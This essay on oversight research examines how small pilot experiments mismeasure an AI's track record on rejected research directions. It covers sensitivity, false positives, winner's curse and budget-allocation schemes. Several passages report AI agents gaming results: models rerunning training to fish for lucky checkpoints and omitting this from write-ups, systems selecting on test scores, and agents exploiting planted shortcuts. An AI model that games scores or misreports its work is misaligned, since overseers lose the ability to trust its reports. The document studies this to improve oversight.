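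Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but only 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. The method also seems to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Since 3,000 GPU-hours is hundreds of times more than a typical small pilot uses, these results are further evidence that compute was not the only thing missing.

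Newer models took the same test after learning about SDPO, probably from their training data. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it, got negative results in several experiments and gave up. GPT-6 Astra built its method on a partial version of SDPO and scored higher than any other model, though still below the original paper. Human researchers had already shown that SDPO worked, so if Fable 5.1's experiments had been the pilot for a rejected direction, the AI's own testing would have produced a false negative. This is a single case, but the right answer is known, which is rare for rejected directions.

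Poor testing can also produce false positives. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated almost identical training runs until one came out well by luck. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all in its own. This makes it harder to assume that an AI runs its pilots in good faith, although Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate.

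Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the shadow evaluations, where the agents gave up attractive claims and reported negative results. This may be because Epoch AI asked for a higher score, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy reviewers who would look for unsupported claims. If so, the instructions for a pilot could affect whether its errors are mostly false positives or false negatives.

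### Rules for dividing a budget between ideas

If agents divide their effort badly, software could divide it for them. AutoResearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a simple and widely copied approach. One agent edits a training program, runs it for a fixed time, keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. Each attempt builds on the current best version, so the agent is likely to discard an idea after its first change if the idea needs two or three changes to improve the score.

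Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, keep the alternatives available. Their system stores research plans in a tree, in which each new plan modifies an earlier one. At every step it either carries out an untried plan or uses the results of a tried one to write new plans. It chooses at random, but with more weight on plans that look better:

weight of a tried plan = Q^α

weight of an untried plan = (Q₀ × √P)^α

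Q is the average score, from 0 to 1, of the attempts kept in that plan's branch of the tree. Q₀ is the same average for the plan that the untried one came from, and P is an AI's advance estimate, also from 0 to 1, of how promising the untried plan is. The exponent α equals 1 divided by the share of the budget that remains, capped at 10. As the budget runs down, α rises and the choice concentrates on the highest-scoring plans.

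Suppose a tried plan has an average score of 0.6, and an untried plan with the same parent has an estimate of only 0.25. If the parent's average is also 0.6, the untried plan's weight is 0.3^α, and the chances are:

| Budget remaining | α | Chance of choosing the tried plan | Chance of choosing the untried plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% | 6% |
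| 10% or less | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An idea rated poorly in advance therefore has a fair chance of being tested early on and almost none near the end. This is sensible because early results can still guide later decisions, while a surprising result at the last step comes too late to follow up.

Yu and colleagues report an average score 10.3% higher than AutoResearch's on 12 AI research tasks, with 50.6% fewer attempts. Adjusting α to the remaining budget also did better overall than choosing at random, always choosing the leader or keeping α fixed. However, the budget in these tests was the amount of text the agents read and wrote, not GPU time. The best balance might be different for an exploratory budget measured in GPU-hours, although needing half as many attempts should usually save compute too.

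In *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), one AI component groups all the proposals by theme and uses the results so far to rank the groups and the ideas within them. Another decides whether each of several parallel workers should pursue a leading or a neglected group, and then a leading or a neglected idea within it. A planner sets how many workers run at once. Running more workers covers more ideas, but running fewer lets the system learn from each round before it starts the next.

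*AIM* also includes an auditor that compares the code with the idea it was supposed to test. If a worker has built something else, the auditor rewrites the description to match the code, so the score applies to the idea the worker tested. Without this check, an AI could misread a rejected direction, test a different idea and record the failure against the original.

Choi and colleagues compared their system, *AIM*, with ScientistOne, which keeps the best-performing ideas from each round, on ten programming and model-building tasks. *AIM* scored 1.6 percentage points higher on tasks that involved speeding up programs and 4.9 points higher on longer tasks that involved developing models and GPU code. It reached ScientistOne's best score up to 3.1 times faster. These averages come from three runs per task, so the smaller gain is especially uncertain. A mathematical analysis by the same team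 suggests that covering more ideas helps most when many directions look plausible but few are good, which may well be true of a list of rejected proposals.

Both systems are designed to find the best single result, which conflicts with what overseers want when they use pilots to judge an AI: a fair verdict on every direction. Suppose an AI has 30 GPU-hours for ten rejected directions. To find one success, it should soon move most of the time to the two or three that look best, leaving perhaps an hour for each of the others. To learn how many of the ten are good, it would have to keep testing the others. An AI that allocates its budget skilfully could find a valuable idea and still produce several false negatives, and neither study counts how many good ideas its system dropped.

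In its mathematical definitions, *AIM* assumes that each idea leads to one program and uses that program's score as the value of the idea. This leaves out the possibility of a good idea with a bad implementation. In practice the system can revise a failed idea, but a record that counts each pilot once still equates the idea's value with the result of one implementation.

### The idea and the experimenter

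A pilot can fail because the direction is poor or because the AI tested it badly, so an AI with excellent ideas and poor experimental habits would seem to have bad judgment. Experimental skill is also changing quickly. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a compute multiplier of 0.28 in *TasteVal*. If that figure carried over to a pilot, GPT-5.2 would have achieved with 10 GPU-hours what the best human expert could achieve with about 3. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 would have achieved with the same 10 GPU-hours what the expert could achieve with about 23. The conversion is rough because it comes from longer attempts at well-defined problems, but an eightfold difference in under a year would be large enough to turn many failures into successes without any change in the ideas.

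Some of the evidence Kirgis and colleagues gave for their view that agents struggle to change course is already out of date. They cited a complex board game at which leading models did not improve even after 30 attempts. Ou has since reported, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 improve substantially over ten games. Nobody appears to have repeated the shadow evaluations with these models, so it is unclear whether they would also be slower to abandon a research hypothesis. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Overseers who compare this year's pilots with last year's may therefore struggle to tell whether the AI's proposals have improved or only its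 experiments.

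## How do pilot errors change the AI's recorded hit rate?

A good direction can fail its pilot because the AI never gets the method working, because the benefit doesn't appear in a small model, or because random variation hides it. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each problem gives the pilot's sensitivity, s, which is the chance that a pilot succeeds if the direction would work at full scale:

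s = P(the AI makes the method work within the budget) × P(the benefit is present at the pilot's scale) × P(the test detects it)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the three values are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.72, s is about 0.35, so the pilot misses roughly two out of three good directions even though each step usually succeeds. The 0.72 is the power calculated earlier for an improvement of one standard deviation with ten seeds per method. The other two values are guesses, but the evidence on tuning and scale makes them plausible. More seeds would raise only the last probability, and even perfect detection would bring s to just 0.49.

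The chance of making a method work depends heavily on the idea. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six scientific problems. Improvements from ordinary engineering were similar across runs. But on one problem, the improvement depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four runs. Agents that can do all the engineering without human help, as those in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* could, can still fail to make a method work.

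### The recorded hit rate

Some bad directions pass their pilots too. If p is the true hit rate and f is the false-positive rate (the chance that a bad direction passes), the recorded hit rate h is on average

h = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The first term counts good directions that pass, and the second counts bad ones that pass. Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

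Suppose that 6 of 20 rejected directions are good, and that a pilot succeeds with probability s = 0.35 on a good direction and f = 0.05 on a bad one. On average, the good directions produce 2.1 successes and the 14 bad ones produce 0.7, for a total of 2.8. The recorded hit rate is 14%, less than half the true rate of 30% and close to the 3 successes out of 20 in the earlier example.

Now suppose the overseers' own 20 directions include the same share of good ones but receive full funding, which raises s to 0.9. Their recorded hit rate is then about 30%. This makes the overseers look more than twice as good as the AI at choosing directions, even though they are equally good at it.

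The table repeats the calculation for other true hit rates, with f at 5% throughout:

| True hit rate | Recorded with pilots (s = 0.35) | Recorded with full funding (s = 0.9) | Share of pilot successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 27% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 13.5% | 44% |
| 20% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 64% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 30.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 47.5% | 88% |

Pilot errors also make AIs' hit rates look more similar than they are. If half of one AI's rejected ideas are good and only 5% of another's are, the first has ten times the true hit rate but only about three times the recorded rate. Even if every rejected direction were good, the average recorded rate would be 35%. If s equaled f, the recorded rate would be the same whatever the true hit rate.

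### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of error differential verification bias. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes how it arises. Researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by checking its results against a better test, called the reference standard. When the reference standard is expensive or invasive, they may use it on only some patients and check the rest with a weaker method. If they then treat the two checks as interchangeable, their estimate of the test's accuracy will be wrong.

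*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) examines a study of 958 adults with elbow injuries, which tested whether patients who could fully straighten the elbow could safely skip an X-ray. All 647 patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had one, and 2 of those (3.4%) had a fracture. The other 253 had only a later check for continuing problems, which 3 of them (1.2%) reported. If fractures were as common among these 253 patients as among the 58, the weaker check missed about six. Each missed fracture counted as a correct result for the straightening test, so the test looked more accurate than it was. The estimate is rough because it relies on two fractures.

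With research directions, the overseers' decision corresponds to the straightening test. Approved directions get full funding, which corresponds to the X-ray, and rejected ones get a pilot, which is the weaker check. In the example with 20 approved and 20 rejected directions, 30% of each group were good, so the overseers approved half of the good directions and did no better than a coin toss. But the record would show about 6.1 successes among the approved directions and 2.8 among the rejected ones, making it look as though the overseers had approved 69% of the good directions.

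De Groot and colleagues add that the two checks may define the disease differently. Examining a removed appendix can reveal slight inflammation that would have cleared up without surgery, whereas doctors who monitored the same patient instead of operating would have counted them as healthy. Similarly, a pilot measures whether a method helps a small model soon after someone first tries it, which may not be what the overseers want to know.

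The bias can also make a test look worse, which according to Kohn and colleagues happens when the disease becomes detectable only during follow-up. *Verification bias*, from the Catalog of Bias, cites an assessment in which studies with two or more reference standards reported odds ratios (a measure of how well a test separates sick from healthy people) 60% higher on average than studies with one. But it notes that the direction of the bias is hard to predict in any particular case.

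### When the record is too high

Pilots can also make an AI's disagreements look better than they are. The recorded hit rate is below the true one only if

p × (1 − s) > (1 − p) × f

The left side is the share of directions that are good but fail their pilots, and the right side is the share that are bad but pass. The two sides are equal when

p = f / (1 − s + f)

With s at 0.35 and f at 0.05, this break-even point is about 7%. If only 5 of 100 rejected directions are good, the pilots miss about 3 of them but pass about 5 of the 95 bad ones. The recorded hit rate is then 6.5%, slightly above the true 5%.

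Even an excellent test can overstate how often something rare occurs. Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. The test detects about 94% of infections and gives false positives for about 3% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, which would mean that more than half of the positive results were false. The corrected figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the false positive rate was measured on only 32 uninfected people.

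Pilots that catch more good ideas don't remove this problem unless they also reduce false positives. If s rises to 0.6 while f stays at 0.05, the break-even point rises from 7% to 11%, because fewer missed good ideas offset the bad ones that pass. The recorded hit rate becomes more accurate at most true hit rates, but it is too high over a wider range of them.

Pilots can overstate the AI's hit rate and still make it look worse than its overseers. If both have a true hit rate of 5%, the AI's recorded rate is 6.5% with pilots, while the overseers' is 9.3% with full funding. When f, the share of bad directions that pass, is the same for both, the side with the more sensitive test always looks better. But full-scale work probably passes fewer bad directions. If it passes only 1% of them, the overseers' recorded rate falls to about 5.5%, below the AI's 6.5%, even though their directions are equally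 good.

### How many rejected directions are good?

Whether the recorded hit rate is too low or too high therefore depends largely on the true rate, which nobody has measured for rejected directions. The true rate may well be low, because overseers try to reject bad ideas.

A/B tests at software companies provide some evidence on how often reasonable ideas work. These tests show some users the old version of a product and others a changed version. Kohavi (2022) lists success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. Staff had thought these ideas worth testing, so the ideas they turned down were presumably worse. But small changes to a mature product may succeed less often than new research ideas.

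If the true hit rate were 8% to 10%, the recorded rate in the example would be about right, at 7% to 8%, but only because the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. More than half of the recorded successes would still be bad directions, which overseers would discover if they funded them in full.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) describes how misleading a success from a weak test can be. A website reported that a new page design had raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. But fewer than 100 people had seen each version, and the test had a power of only about 3%. Even if a third of such ideas work, a result like this has a 63% chance of being false. Stronger tests also produce many false successes when most ideas have no effect. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analyses 2,766 experiments and estimates that about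 70% of the effects tested were zero and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false.

A low true hit rate also requires overseers who can tell good ideas from bad ones, and there is some evidence that experts can't do this reliably. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Panels of five researchers judged 45 pairs from their own areas of language research. The majority picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A language model trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs picked correctly in 64.4% of the same 45 pairs.

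With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower than measured. Each judgment took only nine minutes on average, and because both ideas in each pair came from published papers, the test probably left out the obviously bad proposals that overseers find easiest to reject. But if overseers are nearly as uncertain about real proposals, the rejected directions could be almost as good as the approved ones. Their true hit rate might then be 20% or 30%, and at those rates the pilots in the example record only about half of it.

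### What makes bad directions pass

The 5% false-positive rate applies only if the AI runs one planned test and that test measures what the overseers care about. If the AI tries several versions of a direction and reports the best one, the direction has several chances to pass by luck.

Suppose an AI tests four versions of a useless method, with new baseline runs each time. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With 20 versions it is 64%. Trying more versions also helps good directions. With three seeds per method, the chance of detecting an improvement of one standard deviation rises from 34% for one version to 81% for the best of four, if every version has that improvement. The table shows what happens to the record if the AI still has a 0.7 chance at each of the earlier steps:

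| True hit rate | Recorded with one version | Recorded with the best of four | Share of best-of-four successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 20% | 90% |
| 30% | 8% | 25% | 52% |

When the true hit rate is 30%, choosing the best version brings the recorded rate much closer to the true one, but more than half of the recorded successes are bad directions. When the true rate is 5%, the recorded rate is about four times too high. This can happen even if the AI is honest, since trying several versions is a normal part of research. The problem arises when the overseers apply a pass mark meant for one test to the best of several.

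Some automated research systems have made this kind of selection by design. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 decide which experiments to report in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidates with the worst training and validation results had the best test scores. Both systems favoured candidates with high test scores, even when their other results were weak. An overseer who reads only the final report will rarely notice. A language model that checked the finished papers for this and other faults was right 51% of the time, and 74% of the time when it could also read the logs and code.

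Bad directions also pass when the AI can raise the score without solving the problem. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that improved the public score but failed on hidden data. Two of the seven models tested also served as judges, and on average they flagged the use of a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. A third judge model, from outside the group, flagged it in 59.5%. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

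One of these tasks is close to a pilot of a worthless direction. Its labels were coin flips, so the correct report was that no method could predict them. The judges still found cheating in 16.3% of runs, although they disagreed more on this task than on the others. If f were 16% in a pilot, the break-even point would rise from 7% to about 20%.

A larger budget can make gaming worse. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between agents' success on the measured task and on the real one grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Giving an AI more time could therefore raise the false-positive rate as well as sensitivity, unless overseers check the results on data the AI can't see.

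The false-positive rate can also change from one AI to the next, so a rate measured on one agent may be quite wrong for a later one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own research software and kept versions with higher scores. On a separate set of 38 programming tests, the original version gamed 55% and a much later one gamed 32%. The rate fell even though the researchers had not selected for honesty, but with so few tests the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

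Gains that shrink as models grow, such as those from new optimizers, also raise f. More seeds or honest reporting won't prevent this, because the benefit is real at the pilot's scale.

A stricter pass mark lets fewer bad directions through but usually rejects more good ones. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with AI-written programs for 18 classification tasks. In one of its two set-ups, an AI always adopted the best-looking idea, and on 33.3% of tasks that idea was actually worse than the baseline. When the AI could keep the baseline instead, that figure fell to 16.7%, but the AI turned down a useful idea on 27.8% of tasks.

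### Too few successes, but too large

An AI's record can understate how many of its directions work while overstating how much the successful ones help. The overstatement occurs because, as in the clinical pilots described earlier, a method is more likely to pass if the test happens to overestimate its benefit.

Take a method whose true improvement is one standard deviation (σ). The table sets the chances of passing calculated earlier beside the average improvement that the pilot reports when the method does pass:

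| Seeds per method | Chance of passing | Average improvement reported after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3.1σ |
| 3 | 34% | 1.9σ |
| 10 | 72% | 1.2σ |

With one seed, the record misses five out of six methods of this kind and makes the sixth look three times as good as it is. Overseers who fund that method in full will probably be disappointed, even though the AI was right that it works.

Choosing the best of several candidates exaggerates the improvement further. If 16 changes to a method have no effect, the best of the 16 will score on average 1.77σ above its true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. At each step, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of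 test questions. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 other questions.

The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the real accuracy with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones were real improvements. Because most proposals were bad and the test was noisy, many of the accepted changes passed by luck.

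Repeating an experiment often lowers the best result. In the *Phantom Gains* example mentioned earlier, accuracy rose 4.0 points with one seed but fell 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. An AI that reported its best run would have recorded a useful gain. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares an evolutionary search, which builds on its best candidates, with a random search for extra rewards to guide a learning agent. The best candidate from the evolutionary search scored 0.707, and the best from the random search scored 0.610. When the researchers retested three finalists from each search with new seeds, all three from the evolutionary search scored lower, while all three from the random search scored higher. The winner's curse would explain the falls but not the rises, so the new seeds may have suited the random search's candidates better. To guard against lucky runs, the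 system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reruns its leading candidates with new seeds and reports the new average.

Rerunning a program with new seeds tests only that implementation of an idea, but overseers may want to know how well the idea would work in another implementation. Ning and colleagues had an AI write five programs for each of four ideas per task, then picked the idea with the highest average score and kept its best program. On separate test data, the kept programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 percentage points in one set-up and 0.80 in the other. Twelve new programs written from the same idea descriptions averaged gains of only 0.10 and 0.35 points. A few tasks accounted for most of this difference, which was tiny on a typical task. Where the difference was large, overseers would have been right to reuse the program, but they should not have expected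 other implementations of the idea to do as well.

### How a poor record could make itself worse

If overseers use the record to set the next exploratory budget, an AI with a poor record gets smaller pilots, which miss more of its good ideas. The two rounds below model how this could happen, but nobody appears to have observed it in practice.

Two hypothetical AIs have equally good rejected directions, with a true hit rate of 30%. In the first round, each runs 20 pilots with s at 0.35 and f at 0.05. The average is 2.8 successes, but about one AI in five will have at most one, and about one in seven will have five or more. In this example, the first AI has one success and the second has five, so the overseers halve the first AI's budget per pilot and double the second's.

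With half the budget, the first AI can try half as many configurations, which lowers its chance of making a good method work from 0.7 to about 0.45. It can also afford only five seeds per method instead of ten, which lowers the power from 0.72 to 0.47. If the pilot's model stays the same size, s falls to about 0.15. For the second AI, the same calculation with twice the budget raises s to about 0.60. In the second round, their expected records are:

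| | Successes in round 1 | Budget in round 2 | Sensitivity in round 2 | Expected record in round 2 | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 1 of 20 | Half | 0.15 | 8% | 30% |
| Second AI | 5 of 20 | Double | 0.60 | 21% | 30% |

The overseers would probably take the second round as confirmation of the first, although the only difference between the AIs was luck.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result. When researchers collect more data on options that have done well so far, the average result for each option tends to be too low. An option that starts with good luck gets more trials, which bring its average back towards the truth, while one that starts with bad luck gets fewer and keeps its poor average. Suppose two treatments each work half the time, and a doctor tries each once, then gives the third patient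 the one that did better. On average, each treatment's recorded success rate will be about 44%.

In that example, bad luck only reduces the number of later trials. In the exploratory budget model, it also makes them less accurate, because a smaller budget lowers the sensitivity of each new pilot. The bias can also run the other way. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that an option's average can be too high when someone picks the option because of its results, so overseers who tested several AIs and promoted the one with the best record could overestimate it.

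Budget cuts can't push the expected record below 3.5%, because 70% of the directions in this model are bad and 5% of those pass by luck. Overseers who trust an AI less may also reject more of its good proposals, which would raise the true hit rate among its rejected directions and could partly offset the effect of the cuts.

Budget cuts lower the recorded hit rate most for AIs with good ideas. In the model, halving the budget lowers the expected recorded rate from 14% to 8% for an AI with a true hit rate of 30%, but only from 6.5% to 5.5% for an AI with a true hit rate of 5%. This shrinks the gap between their recorded rates from about 7.5 percentage points to about 2.5, so the overseers would find it much harder to tell which AI has the better ideas.

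## How could a pilot be designed so that failure is informative?

A failed pilot is good evidence against a direction only if a good direction would probably have passed. Making a pass more likely for good directions requires more compute or testing fewer other ideas.

### Few directions or many

Suppose an exploratory budget covers 60 training runs, and every good direction beats the baseline by one standard deviation between seeds (σ). Suppose also that 30% of the rejected directions are good and that 5% of the bad ones pass. Leaving tuning and scale aside, a pilot's sensitivity is then just the power calculated earlier. The AI could divide the runs in several ways:

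| Plan for 60 runs | Chance that a good direction passes | Good directions found | Bad directions passed | Recorded hit rate | Chance that a failed direction is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 directions, 1 seed per method | 17% | 1.57 | 1.05 | 9% | 27% |
| 10 directions, 3 seeds per method | 34% | 1.01 | 0.35 | 14% | 23% |
| 3 directions, 10 seeds per method | 72% | 0.65 | 0.11 | 25% | 11% |

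Testing ten directions thinly finds about one good direction on average, while testing three thoroughly finds about 0.65. The thin plan is therefore better for discovery, but its measured hit rate is 14%, compared with 25% for the thorough plan and a true rate of 30%. Its failures are also less informative, because a failed three-seed test lowers the chance that a direction is good only from 30% to 23%.

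Three pilots are still too few to judge an AI. All three would fail about 42% of the time, and the result would apply to the other rejected directions only if the three were a random sample. Testing all ten directions with ten seeds per method would take 200 runs.

Companies that test changes to their products face the same choice, and they mostly care about discovery. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) calculates how Netflix should divide a fixed pool of users among tests to get the largest total improvement. If tests cost nothing to set up, the company should run far more, much smaller tests and adopt ideas at a p-value threshold closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. Even with a fixed cost for each test, the best number of tests was still several times higher than the number Netflix currently runs.

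Sudijono and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Azevedo and others that supports running many small tests when a few ideas have very large effects. Research directions may well fit this pattern. Thin pilots are reasonably good at catching large effects but tend to miss modest ones. An improvement of 2σ passes a three-seed pilot 79% of the time.

An overseer judging an AI needs a fair verdict on every direction. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) comes closer to this aim by dividing a fixed budget among a known set of experiments to control the false-negative rate in each, though this will usually mean fewer discoveries.

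Thin pilots would also reward an AI for proposing many weak ideas if its freedom depended on the number of successes. In the example, 30 one-seed pilots produce an average of 2.6 recorded successes, while three thorough ones produce 0.75. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this problem in companies that pay engineers when a new feature passes a noisy test and goes live. An engineer can then profit from testing a feature they know is weak.

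One remedy is to pay engineers for the feature's long-run value, but this can fail when the company can't charge them for the full harm a bad feature does. In some of those cases, the best contract combines both kinds of payment. Overseers could similarly credit an AI both for passing the pilot and for how its directions do after full funding, but they would have to fully fund some of the directions to find out.

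### A looser pass mark for a first test

When a larger test will follow, the pilot can let many bad directions through. *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* (Wilson, Hall and colleagues, 2025) works through a medical example, a programme to help adults with learning disabilities manage type 2 diabetes. Under the paper's assumptions about costs and benefits, the best pilot had 41 participants in each group. It would pass an ineffective treatment 39% of the time and detect a worthwhile effect 89% of the time. Only 1.6% of ineffective treatments would pass both the pilot and the larger trial.

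With the same 39% pass mark, a three-seed pilot of a training method would detect an improvement of σ 83% of the time instead of 34%. A failure would lower the chance that the direction is good from 30% to 11%. The ten-seed pilot with a strict pass mark achieves the same reduction but needs more than three times as many runs.

A loose pass mark also makes a pass much weaker evidence that a direction is good. About half of the directions that passed would be bad, and the recorded hit rate would average 52%, well above the true 30%. Overseers who use a loose pass mark should therefore treat a pass as permission to run a second test, and leave it out of the AI's record until that test is done.

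Testing in just one setting may also help. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, study randomized trials in which a larger trial goes ahead only if a pilot passes a significance test. They prove that if the budget is small enough, the pilot does the most good when all its participants come from a single group. The best group depends on how large an effect the researchers expect there, how well that effect predicts the effect in everyone else, and how much recruitment costs. With a large budget, the pilot should represent the whole target population.

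The analogy suggests that an AI with a few GPU-hours should test a direction on the one task where it ought to help most, instead of spreading the runs over ten. The second test would have to use other tasks, to catch methods that help on one benchmark but not on others, as the method for prompt injection did in Anthropic's August study.

### Several scales instead of one

More seeds and a better pass mark don't help if the direction works only in larger models. Chen and colleagues, who found that film genres helped their recommendation model only with enough data, propose using several small runs to predict the full-scale result:

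1. Train the model with the proposed change at several small scales, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 of the full model size and the full amount of data.
2. Fit the power law loss = a × N^b × D^c to the results, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. In logarithms this is an ordinary linear regression.
3. Extend the fit to full scale. The scatter of the small runs around the fit shows how uncertain the prediction is, which gives an interval as well as a single number.
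4. Calculate the probability that the full-scale loss will be lower than the baseline's, which is already known, by at least some worthwhile margin.

Their rule was to accept a change if it had more than a 90% chance of lowering the loss by 1%. They tested the method on more than 40 changes to three types of recommendation model and compared the predictions with full-scale results. They used a margin of 0.05% for two of the types because the effects were much smaller. The table applies the 90% rule to their results. "Helpful" changes are those that improved the full-scale model by the margin.

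| Scales used | Cost, as a share of one full run | First type: helpful changes accepted | First type: other changes accepted | Other two types: helpful changes accepted | Other two types: other changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 30% | 9 of 11 | 2 of 19 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 55% | 10 of 11 | 2 of 19 | 4 of 7, with a fifth at 90.0% | 1 of 4 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 91% | 10 of 11 | 1 of 19 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 4 |

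For the first type of model, five runs give good error rates, with a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a false-positive rate of about 0.11. When the effects were small, though, one more run could reverse the verdict. The estimated chance that adding genre information helped was 13% after four runs, 60% after five and 91% after six. The estimated chance that adding an attention module to a click-prediction model helped fell from 92% to zero with the fifth run.

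The compute figures in the table assume that the model and the data shrink together, so a half-scale run uses a quarter of the compute of a full run. The five runs use 1%, 4%, 9%, 16% and 25% of a full run's compute, or 55% in total. Stopping at 0.3 would use only 14%, but the power law has three unknowns and can pass exactly through three points, which would leave no scatter from which to estimate the noise and calculate an interval. If only the data shrink, as in the tests on language models, the five runs together use about one and a half times as much compute as the full run.

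An exploratory budget usually can't cover runs at up to half of full scale, which fit into a few GPU-hours only if the full run takes about ten. To draw any conclusion about an ordinary language model, the AI has to extrapolate much further, and the errors grow with the distance.

Suppose a pilot measures a method's loss at 10 million and 100 million parameters, with equal noise in each measurement, and draws a straight line through the two points on logarithmic scales. If the target is k factors of ten larger than the larger model, the noise in the prediction is √((k + 1)² + k²) times the noise in each measurement. That is 2.2 times at 1 billion parameters, 3.6 times at 10 billion and 5 times at 100 billion. Offsetting the factor of 5 would take 25 times as many runs at each size.

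This assumes that the line is straight. Real curves flatten towards floors that small runs can't estimate precisely, so Lourie and colleagues advise against simply choosing the method with the lowest predicted loss. They think a few well-separated sizes should be more informative than many similar ones. The comparison is most reliable close to the sizes tested.

They also suggest checks that use mostly the same runs: whether the search came close to the best settings, whether good settings become more common in the larger model, whether a lower loss still goes with better performance on tasks, and whether the results follow a scaling law at all. If the expected patterns don't appear, the likely cause is a problem with the tuning, the model or the code. An AI that runs these checks can distinguish a worse method from an experiment that didn't work, and overseers could record the latter as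 inconclusive.

Adding a second model size takes a lot of compute. One run at 34 million parameters uses as much as 64 runs at 4 million, although the larger model needs fewer attempts to find good settings. Lourie and colleagues derive a way to divide a fixed budget between sizes. It typically puts many runs at the smallest size, where they use almost no compute, and allows larger errors at sizes near the middle of the range, which have less influence on the fitted line. They haven't yet tried it in practice.

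They limit their advice to research that keeps the training data fixed, since losses are an unreliable guide when the data change. The AI then has to predict task scores directly, and they cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. The results in *DataDecide* were more hopeful, but other things being equal, a failed pilot of a new dataset is still weaker evidence than one of a new architecture.

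### Funding in stages

Overseers could start with small budgets and add compute where the early results justify it, instead of deciding every budget in advance. One well-known procedure is successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar applied to tuning machine-learning models in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). Every candidate gets the same small budget. The worst half drop out, the rest get more, and this repeats until one remains.

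Some versions keep only a third of the candidates each round. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 81 candidates. All 81 get one unit of compute, the best 27 get three units each, the best nine get nine, and the best three get 27. The total is 324 units, equivalent to 12 full runs of 27 units, compared with 81 full runs if every candidate got one. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), this simple method has outperformed more sophisticated ones that always use the full budget.

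But 54 of the 81 candidates are dropped after 1/27 of a full run, which disadvantages those that improve slowly at first. The agents' work on social bias in Anthropic's August study would probably have been dropped at that point.

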